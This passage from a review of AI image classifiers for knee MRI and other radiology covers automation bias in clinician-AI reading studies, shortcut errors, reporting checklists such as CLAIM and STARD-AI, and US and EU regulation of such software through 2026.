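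The 8,000 aided readings included 833 corrections, in which the system's output was right and the clinician was wrong without it but right with it. They also included 132 misleading events, in which the output was wrong and the clinician was right without it but wrong with it. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, as specificity rose from 86.8% to 97.4%. Sensitivity also rose, from 90.9% to 93.8%, but this increase could be due to chance.

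The doctors with the least relevant training gained most from the system and were also misled most often. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of collapsed lungs, notes the same pattern in research on other kinds of imaging. But experienced doctors also benefited in that study, with emergency specialists gaining 42.6 points in subtle cases.

The Beijing team also published the figures needed to work out how often the clinicians followed wrong outputs.

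| | Clinician right without the system | Clinician wrong without the system |
|---|---|---|
| Output right | 80.2% of readings (0.3% became wrong) | 10.7% of readings (10.4% became right) |
| Output wrong | 7.0% of readings (1.7% became wrong) | 2.1% of readings (0.8% became right) |

The system alone was right about 91% of the time (the sum of the top row). Clinicians reading with it reached 96.4%, so the combination was more accurate than either the system or the average clinician alone. When the clinicians had been wrong and the output was right, they ended up with the right answer 97% of the time (10.4 out of 10.7). When they had been right and the output was wrong, they gave up the right answer about 24% of the time (1.7 out of 7.0), so they evidently weren't accepting every output without thinking.

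The 24% is only a rough measure of the system's influence. People change some of their answers on a second reading anyway, and the team didn't measure this by having a group read the examinations twice without the system. The estimate also depends on very few knees, because all the misleading events came from the roughly 18 of 200 examinations (about 9%) that the system got wrong.

The setting was also artificial, because participants spent seconds on an examination that normally takes minutes, looked at only one ligament, and had no responsibility for a patient. Two of the researchers worked for a medical AI company, and one of them shared a patent on the model with two colleagues.

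The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, and all 20 denied that the system had misled them, although they knew it made mistakes. But the system had misled the group in 132 of the 290 errors they made with it, and experts made 14 of those 132. A hospital therefore can't measure automation bias by asking its staff whether they have been misled.

### Withholding the uncertain outputs

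The share of readings with misleading events was highest at scores between about 0.05 and 0.53, where the screen showed a confidence of only 25%. This low figure was evidently not enough of a warning. The display may have caused some of the errors by showing the less likely answer, because if a yes-or-no diagnosis is right only 25% of the time, the opposite diagnosis is right 75% of the time.

The team proposed hiding the outputs most likely to mislead. They modelled how the chances of a correction and of a misleading event varied with the system's score, and found that a misleading event was more likely than a correction at scores between about 0.10 and 0.88. Of the 200 examinations, 16 had scores in this range. They estimated that hiding the output for those 16 would reduce misleading events from 132 to 77 (41.7%), while corrections would fall only from 833 to 806.

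The researchers simulated this reduction by replacing the aided answers for the 16 examinations with the answers the same clinicians had given without the system. They also chose the score range using the same readings on which they measured the benefit, which tends to overstate it. Even in the simulation, total errors fell only from 290 to 265, raising accuracy from 96.4% to 96.7%. The remaining 77 misleading events came from outputs with scores closer to 0 or 1, which the software would still display.

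In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence collaborative performance*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) extended the idea by using an auditor model instead of a fixed score range. This second model predicts which of the first model's outputs are likely to be wrong or uncertain. Their data came from emergency departments in Nashville and Boston and included no images. The tasks were to predict at triage which patients would die or need intensive care, and at discharge which would return within 30 days.

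The clinicians' original decisions came from hospital records, but Brown and colleagues simulated how the clinicians would respond to the model. In the simulation, clinicians always accepted warnings about certain high-risk patients, such as those on many medicines, and accepted 20% of warnings about other patients. They never accepted a prediction that a patient was less ill than they had thought. The table gives AUCs, with the range for three kinds of auditor in the last column.

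| Task | Model alone | Clinicians alone | With every output shown | With some outputs hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Nashville | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.773 to 0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.881 | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.806 to 0.811 |
| Discharge, Nashville | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.905 to 0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.885 to 0.917 |

Hiding the model's outputs helped when the clinicians were better than the model, but reduced the benefit when the model was better. In Boston, clinicians making discharge decisions would have done best without a model. A hospital therefore needs to compare its own readers with the system before deciding whether to hide outputs.

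Real clinicians may also react to a missing output. Brown and colleagues point out that users who learn that the software hides its doubtful predictions may trust the displayed ones more. If nobody updates the auditor, new kinds of error could then reach readers who have stopped checking for them.

### Four residents and 23 findings

The German model for 23 knee conditions gave a less favourable result than the Beijing system, partly because many of the conditions are harder to judge than an ACL tear. Vuskov and colleagues asked four radiology residents to read 50 examinations from Aachen, first without the model and four weeks later with it. Two were first-year residents who had never read a knee MRI, and two were final-year residents who had read at least 70 under supervision. Two musculoskeletal radiologists reread the examinations together to set the correct answers.

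In the second session, the reporting form was pre-filled with the model's yes or no answer for each condition, which the residents could change. A colour showed how reliable the model was for that condition: green for an AUC above 0.85, yellow for 0.75 to 0.85, and red for below 0.75.

| | Model alone | First-year, without and with | Final-year, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all 23 conditions | 79% | 72%, 76% | 82%, 82% |
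| Sensitivity, all 23 | 68% | 53%, 73% | 72%, 78% |
| Specificity, all 23 | 79% | 78%, 74% | 84%, 81% |
| Accuracy, 14 green or yellow conditions | 86% | 76%, 84% | 87%, 88% |

Both pairs of residents found more of the abnormalities with the model but also raised more false alarms. The first-year residents became more accurate but remained less accurate than the model alone. The final-year residents' overall accuracy did not improve, although they read about 10% faster. Because the session with the model always came second, some of these changes may be due to practice.

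The researchers also counted how often residents switched to the model's answer when it differed from their own, and how often the switch was correct.

| Colour | First-year: switched | First-year: switches that were right | Final-year: switched | Final-year: switches that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 85% | 71% | 57% | 61% |
| Yellow | 80% | 75% | 51% | 61% |
| Red | 78% | 50% | 52% | 47% |

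The red label made little difference. First-year residents accepted 78% of the red answers that contradicted their own, compared with 85% of the green ones, although switching to a red answer was right only half the time.

The published figures allow a rough comparison with the 24% in Beijing. On the nine red conditions, the model was right about 68% of the time and the first-year residents about 66%. The model and the resident disagreed in 41% of readings, so the resident was right and the model wrong in about 19 of every 100 readings. The residents switched from right to wrong in about 16 of every 100, so they gave up roughly four in five of these correct answers. By the same calculation, the final-year residents gave up a little under half.

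The difference from Beijing probably has several causes. These residents had less experience with the knee than most of the Beijing doctors, and they knew the patient's age and sex but not the history. Many of the red conditions, such as meniscal degeneration, have no sharp boundary. The form was also prefilled with the model's answers, so disagreeing took an extra click.

The residents agreed with each other more when they used the model. Between the two first-year residents, kappa rose from 0.17 to 0.53. That is an improvement if they agree on the right answer, but two readers who follow the same wrong output will also agree. A hospital that uses a second reader as a safeguard gets less protection if both readers have seen the model's output.

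### Stronger effects in mammography

Researchers can also measure automation bias by planting errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product but the researchers had made up. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion* breaks down the results by the radiologists' experience.

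| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These drops combine the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, so they don't measure automation bias alone. The researchers acknowledged that they had no readings without AI for comparison, Diagnostic Imaging reported. If an inexperienced reader would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly without any suggestion, wrong suggestions would account for only 40 points of the 60-point drop. A reader can also move more easily between neighbouring categories on the mammogram scale than from an intact ligament to a torn one. Even so, fewer than half of the very experienced radiologists' ratings were correct when the suggestion was wrong.

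A wrong "normal" can also change where a radiologist looks. In an eye-tracking study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly marked cancers as normal. They looked directly at the cancers less often and for less time. To catch a lesion the system missed, the reader has to search the whole image unprompted, whereas a false alarm marks a place to check.

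### Do explanations help?

The evidence is discouraging for developers' frequent suggestion that clinicians would catch more errors if the system explained its answers, for example with a heat map. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its prediction and 88.5% when they also saw which pixels had influenced the prediction. The last increase was not statistically significant. The surgeons always went through the conditions in that order, so some of the first increase may come from seeing the scans a second time.

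The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports on an experiment that compared two kinds of explanation for AI advice: local explanations, which concern the particular image, and more general ones. Physicians trusted the advice more quickly with local explanations, whether or not it was right. When the AI was right, physicians were 92.8% accurate with local explanations and 85.3% accurate with general ones. When it was wrong, they were 23.6% and 26.1% accurate, respectively.

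A 2023 randomised trial in *JAMA* came closer to the problem of shortcuts by testing explanations of a model with a built-in bias. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes how Jabbour and co-authors gave several hundred clinicians in 13 American states nine short case descriptions of acutely ill hospital patients. The biased model made the clinicians less accurate, and image-based explanations did not protect them. An explanation helps only if it lets the reader recognise that the model's reasoning is wrong.

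### Why a shortcut error is hard to recognise

A radiologist can often see why a classifier made an ordinary error. If it mistakes the stripes in a normal ACL for a tear, the radiologist can examine them and reject the output. When the classifier relies on a shortcut, the radiologist may find no visible cause for the error. People cannot see the difference in field strength that misled the networks of Won and colleagues, and a heat map can miss a cue that covers the whole image.

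The network's wrong answers can also seem plausible to the doctor. The hospital sends most of its sports injuries to scanner A, so the network's high scores on that scanner match the doctor's suspicion of a tear. A low score for an outpatient on scanner B fits the expectation that nothing serious is wrong.

A radiologist reading one examination at a time is unlikely to notice the pattern in shortcut errors. The network in that example never reports a tear on scanner B, but 90% of the knees scanned there are intact, so it is right 90% of the time. A radiologist who reads 20 of these knees would expect only two tears. To notice the pattern, they would have to find both tears, remember that the system had missed them, and see that both came from the same scanner. A monthly count of missed tears for each scanner would reveal the problem much sooner.

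Hiding uncertain outputs may not help either. A strong shortcut can make a network highly confident in its wrong answers, because the cue almost always matched the correct answer during training. An auditor model trained on the same hospital's data would also have learned to treat the cue as reliable.

### Should some examinations go to the system alone?

Because clinicians can make a good system's results worse, some researchers propose dividing examinations between people and software. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues make the most detailed case for this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised 2025), using chest X-rays. They had 227 radiologists read X-rays from 324 past patients, with or without the AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The reference standard was the average opinion of five chest specialists.

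The AI had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists' estimates moved about 18% closer to its predictions, but their average performance did not improve. The clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%. They did better when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and worse when it was uncertain. In Beijing, too, the rate of misleading events was highest when the system was uncertain, although more than half of these events came from outputs with scores closer to 0 or 1.

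To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how a radiologist combines the two opinions:

$$\log O_{\text{after}} = b \log R_{\text{AI}} + d \log O_{\text{own}}.$$

Here $O_{\text{own}}$ is the odds of a finding in the radiologist's own judgement, $O_{\text{after}}$ is the odds after seeing the AI's prediction, and $R_{\text{AI}}$ is the strength of the evidence in that prediction. A radiologist who combined the evidence correctly would give both a weight of 1, with $R_{\text{AI}}$ counting only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own judgement. In the best-fitting model, $b$ was 0.26 and $d$ was 0.87, so the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. In that model they also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both were based on the same X-ray.

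Suppose that 15% of patients have a finding. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance at 30%, while the AI gives 40% based on the same shadow. Moving from 15% to 40% multiplies the odds of the finding by 3.8. With a weight of 0.26 on the AI and 1 on their own judgement, the radiologist moves from 30% to 38%. If the AI detected nothing that the radiologist had missed, the estimate should have stayed at 30%. Giving the AI full weight would have raised it to 62%, so the low weight here limits the harm from counting the shadow twice.

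Agarwal and colleagues then calculated the best way to divide cases between radiologists and the AI, allowing for the cost of radiologists' time. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If it costs far more, radiologists should read about half of them. The best policy rarely has a radiologist read a case with the AI's prediction.

This is a serious argument against assuming that human review always makes a system safer. A radiologist who nearly always agrees with the output adds cost and delay but little protection, and one who wrongly overrules it does harm. But the result does not transfer easily to the knee. The AI was developed at Stanford and tested on Stanford patients, so the study is little guide to how it would perform alone at an unfamiliar hospital. The calculation also covers one finding at a time, whereas a radiologist reports on the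 whole examination. Even the German model's 23 conditions do not include fractures or bone tumours, so a knee with none of the listed conditions may still be abnormal.

The Beijing figures support having clinicians review the system's readings. The system alone would have been wrong in 9.1% of readings, while clinicians using it were wrong in 3.6%. The experts were already 96.5% accurate without it, so letting the system decide alone would have given their patients less accurate readings.

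Shortcuts make autonomous reporting riskier still. Suppose the two-scanner hospital lets its network sign off the knees with the lowest scores, those from scanner B without the sign of injury. Of these 740 knees, 20 have a torn ACL, a miss rate of 2.7%. The same software is then installed at another hospital, where the only scanner resembles scanner B but 35% of patients have a tear. Of 1,000 knees there, the software signs off the 590 without the sign of injury, and 70 of these have a tear. The miss rate is now 12%, although the software's estimate of the chance of a tear is still 3%. No radiologist would see these knees, so the hospital might not learn of the errors for months.

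Radiologists should therefore review every joint MRI for now. Hospitals can test autonomous reporting without risk to patients by running the software in the background while radiologists read every scan as usual. They can then count the injuries in the examinations the software would have signed off. This takes many cases, because even if none of 300 such knees had an injury, the true miss rate could be as high as 1%.

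### What makes a review effective

Clinicians who form their own opinion before seeing the system's output can compare the two, and the hospital can measure automation bias. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review, recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then examining changes from right to wrong as well as corrections. A hospital that cannot do this for every examination could use a random sample, hiding the output until the clinician has recorded an initial decision.

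Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's prediction does not guarantee that a clinician's final reading will be good. In one version of the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists read each X-ray without the AI and then saw its prediction. Data from that version contributed to the finding that AI could make confident radiologists less accurate.

Reviewers need all the images and the patient's history, because these give them information the system lacks. If they open only the slice the software marked, they cannot find a tear elsewhere. They also need to check whether the images were good enough for the system. The thyroid review describes an ultrasound experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator, and its advice did not improve the operators' decisions about biopsies. MRI depends less on the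 operator's technique, but movement or a missing sequence can still cause a classifier to make errors.

Checking takes time, and saving time is one of the main reasons for buying these systems. In Beijing, the orthopaedic doctors without sports-medicine training spent almost half as long on each examination when they used the system. They were also much more accurate, so faster reading is not always careless. But if a department raises its daily quota to match the time saved, its readers have less time to notice when the output is wrong.

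Finally, readers must have the authority to overrule the system and be able to do so easily. Dratsch told RSNA that automation bias may decrease if users feel accountable for their own decisions. The software can support that sense of accountability by leaving the form blank until the reader has answered. Hospitals should record overrides, but asking for a written reason only when the reader disagrees gives busy readers an incentive to agree. Readers should also be able to answer "uncertain" and send the examination to a specialist, who should give an opinion before seeing the system's output.

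## What must a study report before its result can be trusted?

Most hospitals first learn of a system's accuracy from a published paper, which may leave out the details that would reveal leakage, faulty labels or a shortcut. Reporting guidelines list what a paper should state so that readers can look for these problems. Several guidelines now cover AI, each for a different stage of research.

### Which guideline applies at which stage?

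CLAIM, the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging, is the most specific list for studies that build an imaging classifier or test it on stored scans. It first appeared in 2020, and Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024) published the current version after 72 doctors, AI scientists, editors and statisticians completed two rounds of a survey on its contents. It has 44 items, from the title to the funding. Authors mark each one "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and give the page where the information appears.

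The update also discourages the word "validation", which machine-learning researchers often use for the tuning set and doctors may take as proof that a system works. It recommends "internal testing" and "external testing" instead.

TRIPOD+AI covers models that estimate the probability of a present or future condition, whether they use regression or machine learning. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, April 2024) replaced a 2015 checklist. It applies to a network that predicts who will need a knee replacement. An ACL classifier can fall under both TRIPOD+AI and CLAIM.

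STARD-AI is a reporting guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy. The general STARD 2015 checklist covers the definitions of the test and the reference standard, the time between the two, and the flow of patients through the study, according to *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer*. A knee MRI study with arthroscopy as its reference standard would report the delay between the scan and arthroscopy and the number of patients who never had arthroscopy.

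Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published the AI version of STARD on 15 September 2025, after most of the knee studies discussed so far, in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. According to the 2021 plan for the guideline, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, much of the evidence for diagnostic algorithms had appeared without any AI-specific guideline, which made studies hard to compare.

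DECIDE-AI (2022) applies when clinicians first use an AI system to care for real patients. It has 17 AI-specific reporting items and 10 general ones. *Black box no more*, a review of AI governance for medical imaging and radiotherapy in the UK, places DECIDE-AI between development on a computer and large clinical trials. The Beijing experiment did not reach this stage because its readers were not responsible for any patient's care.

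*Critical Appraisal Tools for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Studies* includes two checklists from 2020 for clinical trials. SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol, the plan that researchers write before a trial, and CONSORT-AI covers the report they write afterwards. A reader can compare the protocol with the report to check whether the researchers changed the main outcome or the analysis. In a knee trial, for example, they might have planned to count missed tears but reported only reading time.

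Reviewers use PROBAST+AI, the updated version of the bias tool PROBAST, to judge how likely it is that a study's design distorted its result. This differs from a reporting guideline, which authors use to decide what to write. *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)* (2021) planned the two as separate products, but people still confuse them. For example, a figure caption in the meniscal review by Mohammadi and colleagues calls both TRIPOD and the original PROBAST "reporting guidelines".

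None of these lists is specific to joints. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology* (2026) reviewed 16 publications. Half were general. The specialties it names for the other half include prostate MRI, neuroradiology and heart imaging, but not musculoskeletal imaging. Researchers studying the knee therefore have to work out for themselves which scan details matter.

### What a joint MRI study should state

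CLAIM's item on image acquisition covers "all relevant parameters" but lists only the manufacturer, MRI sequence and slice thickness as examples. No item mentions field strength, reconstruction software or the threshold that turns a score into a diagnosis. The table combines these three details with the CLAIM items that matter most for joint MRI.

| What to state | In CLAIM 2024? | Error that a reader could detect |
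|---|---|---|
| Scanner manufacturer, model and field strength | Manufacturer only | A claim of accuracy on scanners that the study never tested |
| Sequences and reconstruction software, with versions | Sequences only | A mismatch between training and test images, or a software change partway through |
| All of the above, separately for injured and uninjured joints | No | A possible shortcut through the scanner or protocol |
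| Referral route, such as emergency department or clinic | Care setting | A mix of patients unlike the reader's own |
| Reference standard, and who applied it | Yes | Incomplete labels or verification bias |
| Whether the split was by slice, examination or patient | Yes | Leakage |
| Exclusions, with numbers and reasons | Yes | A test set without the difficult cases |
| Threshold, and the data used to set it | No | A threshold chosen to suit the test set |
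| Results for each scanner, with confidence intervals | Intervals, but not scanners | Failure on one scanner hidden by a good average |
| Examinations that the system could not process | Missing data in general | Sensitivity calculated only on the easier scans |
| Access to the code or model | Yes | Mistakes that only an independent test can reveal |

The breakdown by injury takes little space and would help readers most in detecting shortcuts. At the two-scanner hospital, most of the torn knees were imaged on scanner A, yet the developers could truthfully report that half of all the knees came from each scanner. Readers would see the imbalance only if the paper gave separate counts of torn and intact knees for each scanner. A study should report these counts for both the training and the test data.

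Leaving out examinations that the software cannot process can change a study's main result. Suppose 150 of 1,000 knees have a tear, and the software rejects 100 examinations because of movement or a missing sequence. If 30 of the rejected knees have a tear and the software finds 108 of the other 120 tears, the study can report a sensitivity of 90%, even though the software found only 72% of all the tears. A radiologist would still read the rejected scans, so patients would not necessarily be harmed, but a hospital needs to know how many scans the software will reject.

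Companies that do not want to release their code could let independent researchers submit images and receive the scores. That would be enough for the shortcut tests that need only a system's output.

### How much do published studies report?

Audits of knee research have found large gaps in reporting. Of the 54 MRI studies that Mead and colleagues reviewed, 21 did not name the scanner, so readers cannot look for a scanner shortcut. Twelve did not report whether the images were 2D or 3D, and 23 did not report whether the developers had used augmentation.

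An older audit that Tejani and colleagues cite scored 36 deep-learning studies of knee X-rays and MRI from 2015 to mid-2020. On average, the studies reported 28 of the 42 items then on the CLAIM checklist, and only four had tested their model on external data.

Mohammadi and colleagues checked their 28 meniscal studies against a modified version of the original TRIPOD. No more than half of the studies reported how the researchers estimated the sample size, how well the model performed in the form TRIPOD requires, where to find supplementary information, or who funded the work.

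These omissions also weaken the reviews that pool such studies. Mohammadi and colleagues wrote to authors whose results were incomplete, but still had enough data from only 15 of the 28 studies for their meta-analysis. Their pooled sensitivity of 81% and specificity of 78% for internal tests come from 12 of the 24 studies that ran such tests. Results from the other 12 could raise or lower these figures.

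Research on bone tumours has similar weaknesses. Himel, Achuthan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of osteosarcoma, a bone cancer that mainly affects adolescents, in *Deep learning applications in osteosarcoma MRI*. They rated the overall risk of bias as high even in studies with more than 80,000 images, and their list of datasets contains only one public collection. The review's abstract describes all 38 models as limited to a single centre, which conflicts with a table in the review that lists data from three hospitals and two multicentre collections.

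Outside musculoskeletal imaging, *Assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) reporting methodology in glioma MRI studies* scored 138 studies of glioma, a type of brain tumour. On average, the studies reported 20 of the 42 items on the CLAIM checklist, and the best reported 31.

*Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Koçak et al., 2025) gives the broadest count, combining data from earlier audits. The 421 studies, which covered many organs, reported a median of 26 of the checklist's 42 items, or 68% of the items that applied to each study. At least half of the studies omitted each of 11 items, including how missing data were handled, sample size, measures of uncertainty, the flow of patients, the patients' characteristics in each part of the data, and an analysis of the system's mistakes. A reader needs most of these to decide whether a test resembles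 ordinary practice.

Even 68% may be too high. In at least half of the papers, the auditors marked the item on how the data were divided (by image, patient or institution) as "not applicable", and the percentage excludes such items. But any study with separate training and test sets must have divided its data at some level. A paper could therefore fail to report whether each patient's images were kept in a single set without lowering its score.

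The scores also depend on who marks the papers. Koçak and colleagues report whether audits used more than one marker for 33 audits. Of these, 28 did, but only three of those audits measured how well the markers agreed. A difference of a few points between two fields may therefore mean little.

### An abstract that claims 97% accuracy

Suppose an abstract reads, "We trained a deep-learning network on 6,000 knee MRI images and validated it on a further 1,200. It detected ACL tears with 97% accuracy." A reader who checked it against the items above would have several questions.

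A study of tear detection should report how many of its images show a tear, because accuracy alone doesn't show how many tears the model missed. A model with 97% accuracy on 1,200 images makes 36 errors. If only 60 of those images show a tear, all 36 errors could be missed tears, in which case the sensitivity would be 40%. The abstract should give sensitivity and specificity separately, along with the classification threshold and how the researchers chose it.

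A study must report how many patients its images come from. At 30 slices per knee, 1,200 images cover only 40 knees. Treating each image as a separate case gives a 95% confidence interval for accuracy of about 96% to 98%, while counting knees, with 39 of 40 correct, gives 87% to nearly 100%. The study must also report whether the training set included other slices from these knees.

"Validated" could mean that the researchers used the 1,200 images to choose between versions of the network. In that case, the abstract contains no test result.

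A study should report whether its scans of torn and intact ligaments came from the same source, because the network could use a difference in source as a shortcut. It should also report who decided which ligaments were torn, whether they left out partial tears, and whether anyone tested the network at another hospital.

CLAIM's item on abstracts already covers the number of patients or examinations, the source of the data, the level of the split, and whether the study was prospective. McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor (2022), in *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts*, stress the quality of abstracts because they influence researchers' decisions. There is room for the answers, as this invented example shows:

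> In this retrospective study, we trained a network on 4,000 knee examinations from one hospital and set its threshold on separate patients there. We tested it on 400 consecutive patients at a second hospital and counted the nine examinations it could not process as errors. Surgery or expert consensus identified 60 ACL tears, 12 of them partial. Sensitivity was 88% (95% interval 78% to 94%) and specificity 90% (86% to 93%). The network found 29 of 32 tears on the 3 T scanner and 24 of 28 on the 1.5 T scanner.

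The accuracy in this version is only 90%, but the version is much more useful to a hospital, which could estimate how many alarms would be false among its own patients. The hospital could also see that the network works on both field strengths, although 28 tears are too few to rule out a moderate difference between them. The paper would still need to report the number of uninjured knees from each scanner.

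### Can a complete report describe a poor study?

A study can satisfy an item on the CLAIM reporting checklist and still have a flawed design. For example, researchers could divide individual slices at random between training and test sets, so that slices from the same patient could appear in both. If they described this split, they could truthfully mark the item on splitting as "yes". The accompanying text advises keeping patients separate, but a "yes" means only that the researchers reported what they did. Tejani and colleagues note that CLAIM was never meant as a scoring system, although other researchers have used it as one.

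The meniscal studies confirm that good reporting does not guarantee good design. Mohammadi and colleagues considered adherence to TRIPOD acceptable overall but rated most of the same studies at high risk of bias. A hospital that looked only at reporting would trust many studies that it should not. *Quality assessment of machine learning models for diagnostic imaging in orthopaedics* (2022) also found a substantial number of studies at high risk of bias.

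Complete reporting is still useful because it lets readers find the flaw and decide how much it matters. Readers can disregard the 97% if they know the data were split by slice, but if the paper doesn't describe the split, they can't tell whether the study was done carefully.

A statement that a study followed a guideline is much weaker evidence than the reported details. The brain-tumour study *A Deep Learning Model for Preoperative Differentiation of Glioblastoma, Brain Metastasis* reports that its team consulted a register of guidelines in January 2022, chose STARD-AI and followed it. The team may have worked from the published plan, but nobody could have checked the study against the final STARD-AI list, which came out more than three and a half years later. Reviewers should look up the pages that authors cite for each item, and judge the design separately with a tool such as PROBAST+AI.

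### Do checklists improve research?

The evidence that the CLAIM checklist has improved reporting is weak. Koçak and colleagues found that studies published after CLAIM appeared in 2020 reported a significantly larger share of the applicable items than earlier studies did. But the number of items reported did not differ significantly, and neither measure has risen significantly since 2020. If CLAIM were steadily changing how people write papers, adherence should have kept improving as more of them learned about it.

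Comparing earlier and later papers also cannot show that the checklist caused the difference, since the field was maturing anyway. Over the whole period, reporting improved for some items, including sample size, patient flow and the level at which researchers divided the data. It got worse for others, such as the reasons for choosing the reference standard and the measurement of disagreement between readers. The decline in those two matters for knee MRI because so many of the labels depend on a radiologist's judgement.

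Koçak and colleagues cite surveys showing that radiology journals rarely require an AI-specific guideline, which may partly explain the small effect. CLAIM is the one these journals recommend most. Papers in higher-ranked journals followed CLAIM more closely, but that could be because the editors were stricter or the authors had more resources. Reporting may also improve with time, since long-term studies found slow but significant improvements after the older STARD list appeared.

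These results concern only what authors write, and they don't show that using a checklist reduces data leakage or leads researchers to build fewer models that rely on which scanner was used. A checklist could help with both if researchers read it before collecting their data, when they can still record the referral route or balance the scanners. By the time they fill it in for a journal, they can usually only report what is missing.

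## What do regulators and hospitals require before and after installation?

Software that interprets patients' scans is a medical device in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, so a company must obtain authorisation before it can sell a joint MRI classifier to hospitals there. The authorisation is for an intended use, which specifies the patients, images, users and purpose. It is weak evidence that the software will work on a particular hospital's scanners, so the hospital also needs to run its own test.

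### Clearance in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts most radiology software in Class II, the middle of three risk classes. Manufacturers usually bring such software to market through a 510(k) notification, in which they argue that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, called the predicate. Both must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise new questions about safety or effectiveness.

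Clearance is therefore a comparison with an earlier product, called the predicate, and a newly cleared product can become the predicate for another. The FDA (2024) cleared the RemedyLogic AI MRI Lumbar Spine Reader, which measures structures in the lower back, with CoLumbo, a similar program cleared in 2022, as its predicate. The maker of MSKai, another lumbar program, also used CoLumbo as the predicate in its summary for the FDA. On 1 April 2026, the FDA (2026) cleared a program from CoLumbo's maker that measures the neck, with a later version of CoLumbo as its predicate.

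If a low- or moderate-risk device has no predicate, its maker can use the De Novo route. The FDA judges the device on its own evidence and, if satisfied, creates a new device type with specific conditions. Later products can use the device as their predicate. The FDA authorised OsteoDetect, software that detects wrist fractures on X-rays, through this route in 2018. The resulting device type also covers software that detects and characterises findings on MRI, so the maker of a knee-tear detector could probably file a 510(k).

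Makers of this type of device have to show that clinicians read better with the software than without it. RemedyLogic's program is classed as a different type, which processes and measures images, and its maker only had to compare the software's measurements with those of radiologists. Companies therefore have a reason to offer a measuring tool instead of a diagnostic one.

After clearance, a significant change to the algorithm normally requires a new 510(k), unless the FDA has authorised a predetermined change control plan that covers it. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. A plan for a knee classifier might allow retraining on images from a new scanner, provided that sensitivity on a fixed test set stays above a stated minimum. The FDA database entry for the RemedyLogic reader lists no authorised plan.

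### What changed in 2026

In October 2025 a consultancy asked the FDA, on behalf of the radiology AI company Harrison.ai, to relax these rules for detection, diagnosis and triage software. The change would have let companies that already held a clearance for radiology AI launch new capabilities without a new 510(k) if they carried out studies after the launch, according to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*.

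RSNA objected that the exemption would also let entirely new products into clinics without review, at a time when prospective trials of such devices were scarce. In *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026), the American College of Radiology urged the FDA to modify the proposal if it went ahead.

On 1 April 2026, the FDA denied a request to exempt radiology AI devices from 510(k) requirements. It cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after launch, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* (2026). The agency also argued that an earlier clearance does not show that a company is competent to develop its next product. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, reports that the FDA suggested manufacturers use change control plans instead.

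The refusal is consistent with evidence that the accuracy of knee classifiers varies between injuries and between hospitals. Monitoring would detect a poor product only after it had affected patients, and detection would often be slow.

Generative AI may bring larger changes. On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use it, such as software that drafts a whole radiology report. The paper sets no new requirements (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). But the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before such a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Four months earlier, it had refused a similar trade-off for conventional radiology software. Comments are due by 19 October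 2026.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, a manufacturer needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). Software that informs a diagnosis is normally at least Class IIa. It is Class IIb if a decision based on it could seriously harm a patient's health or lead to surgery, and Class III if the harm could be fatal or irreversible. For all three classes, a notified body, an organisation designated by national authorities, assesses the manufacturer's quality system and technical evidence.

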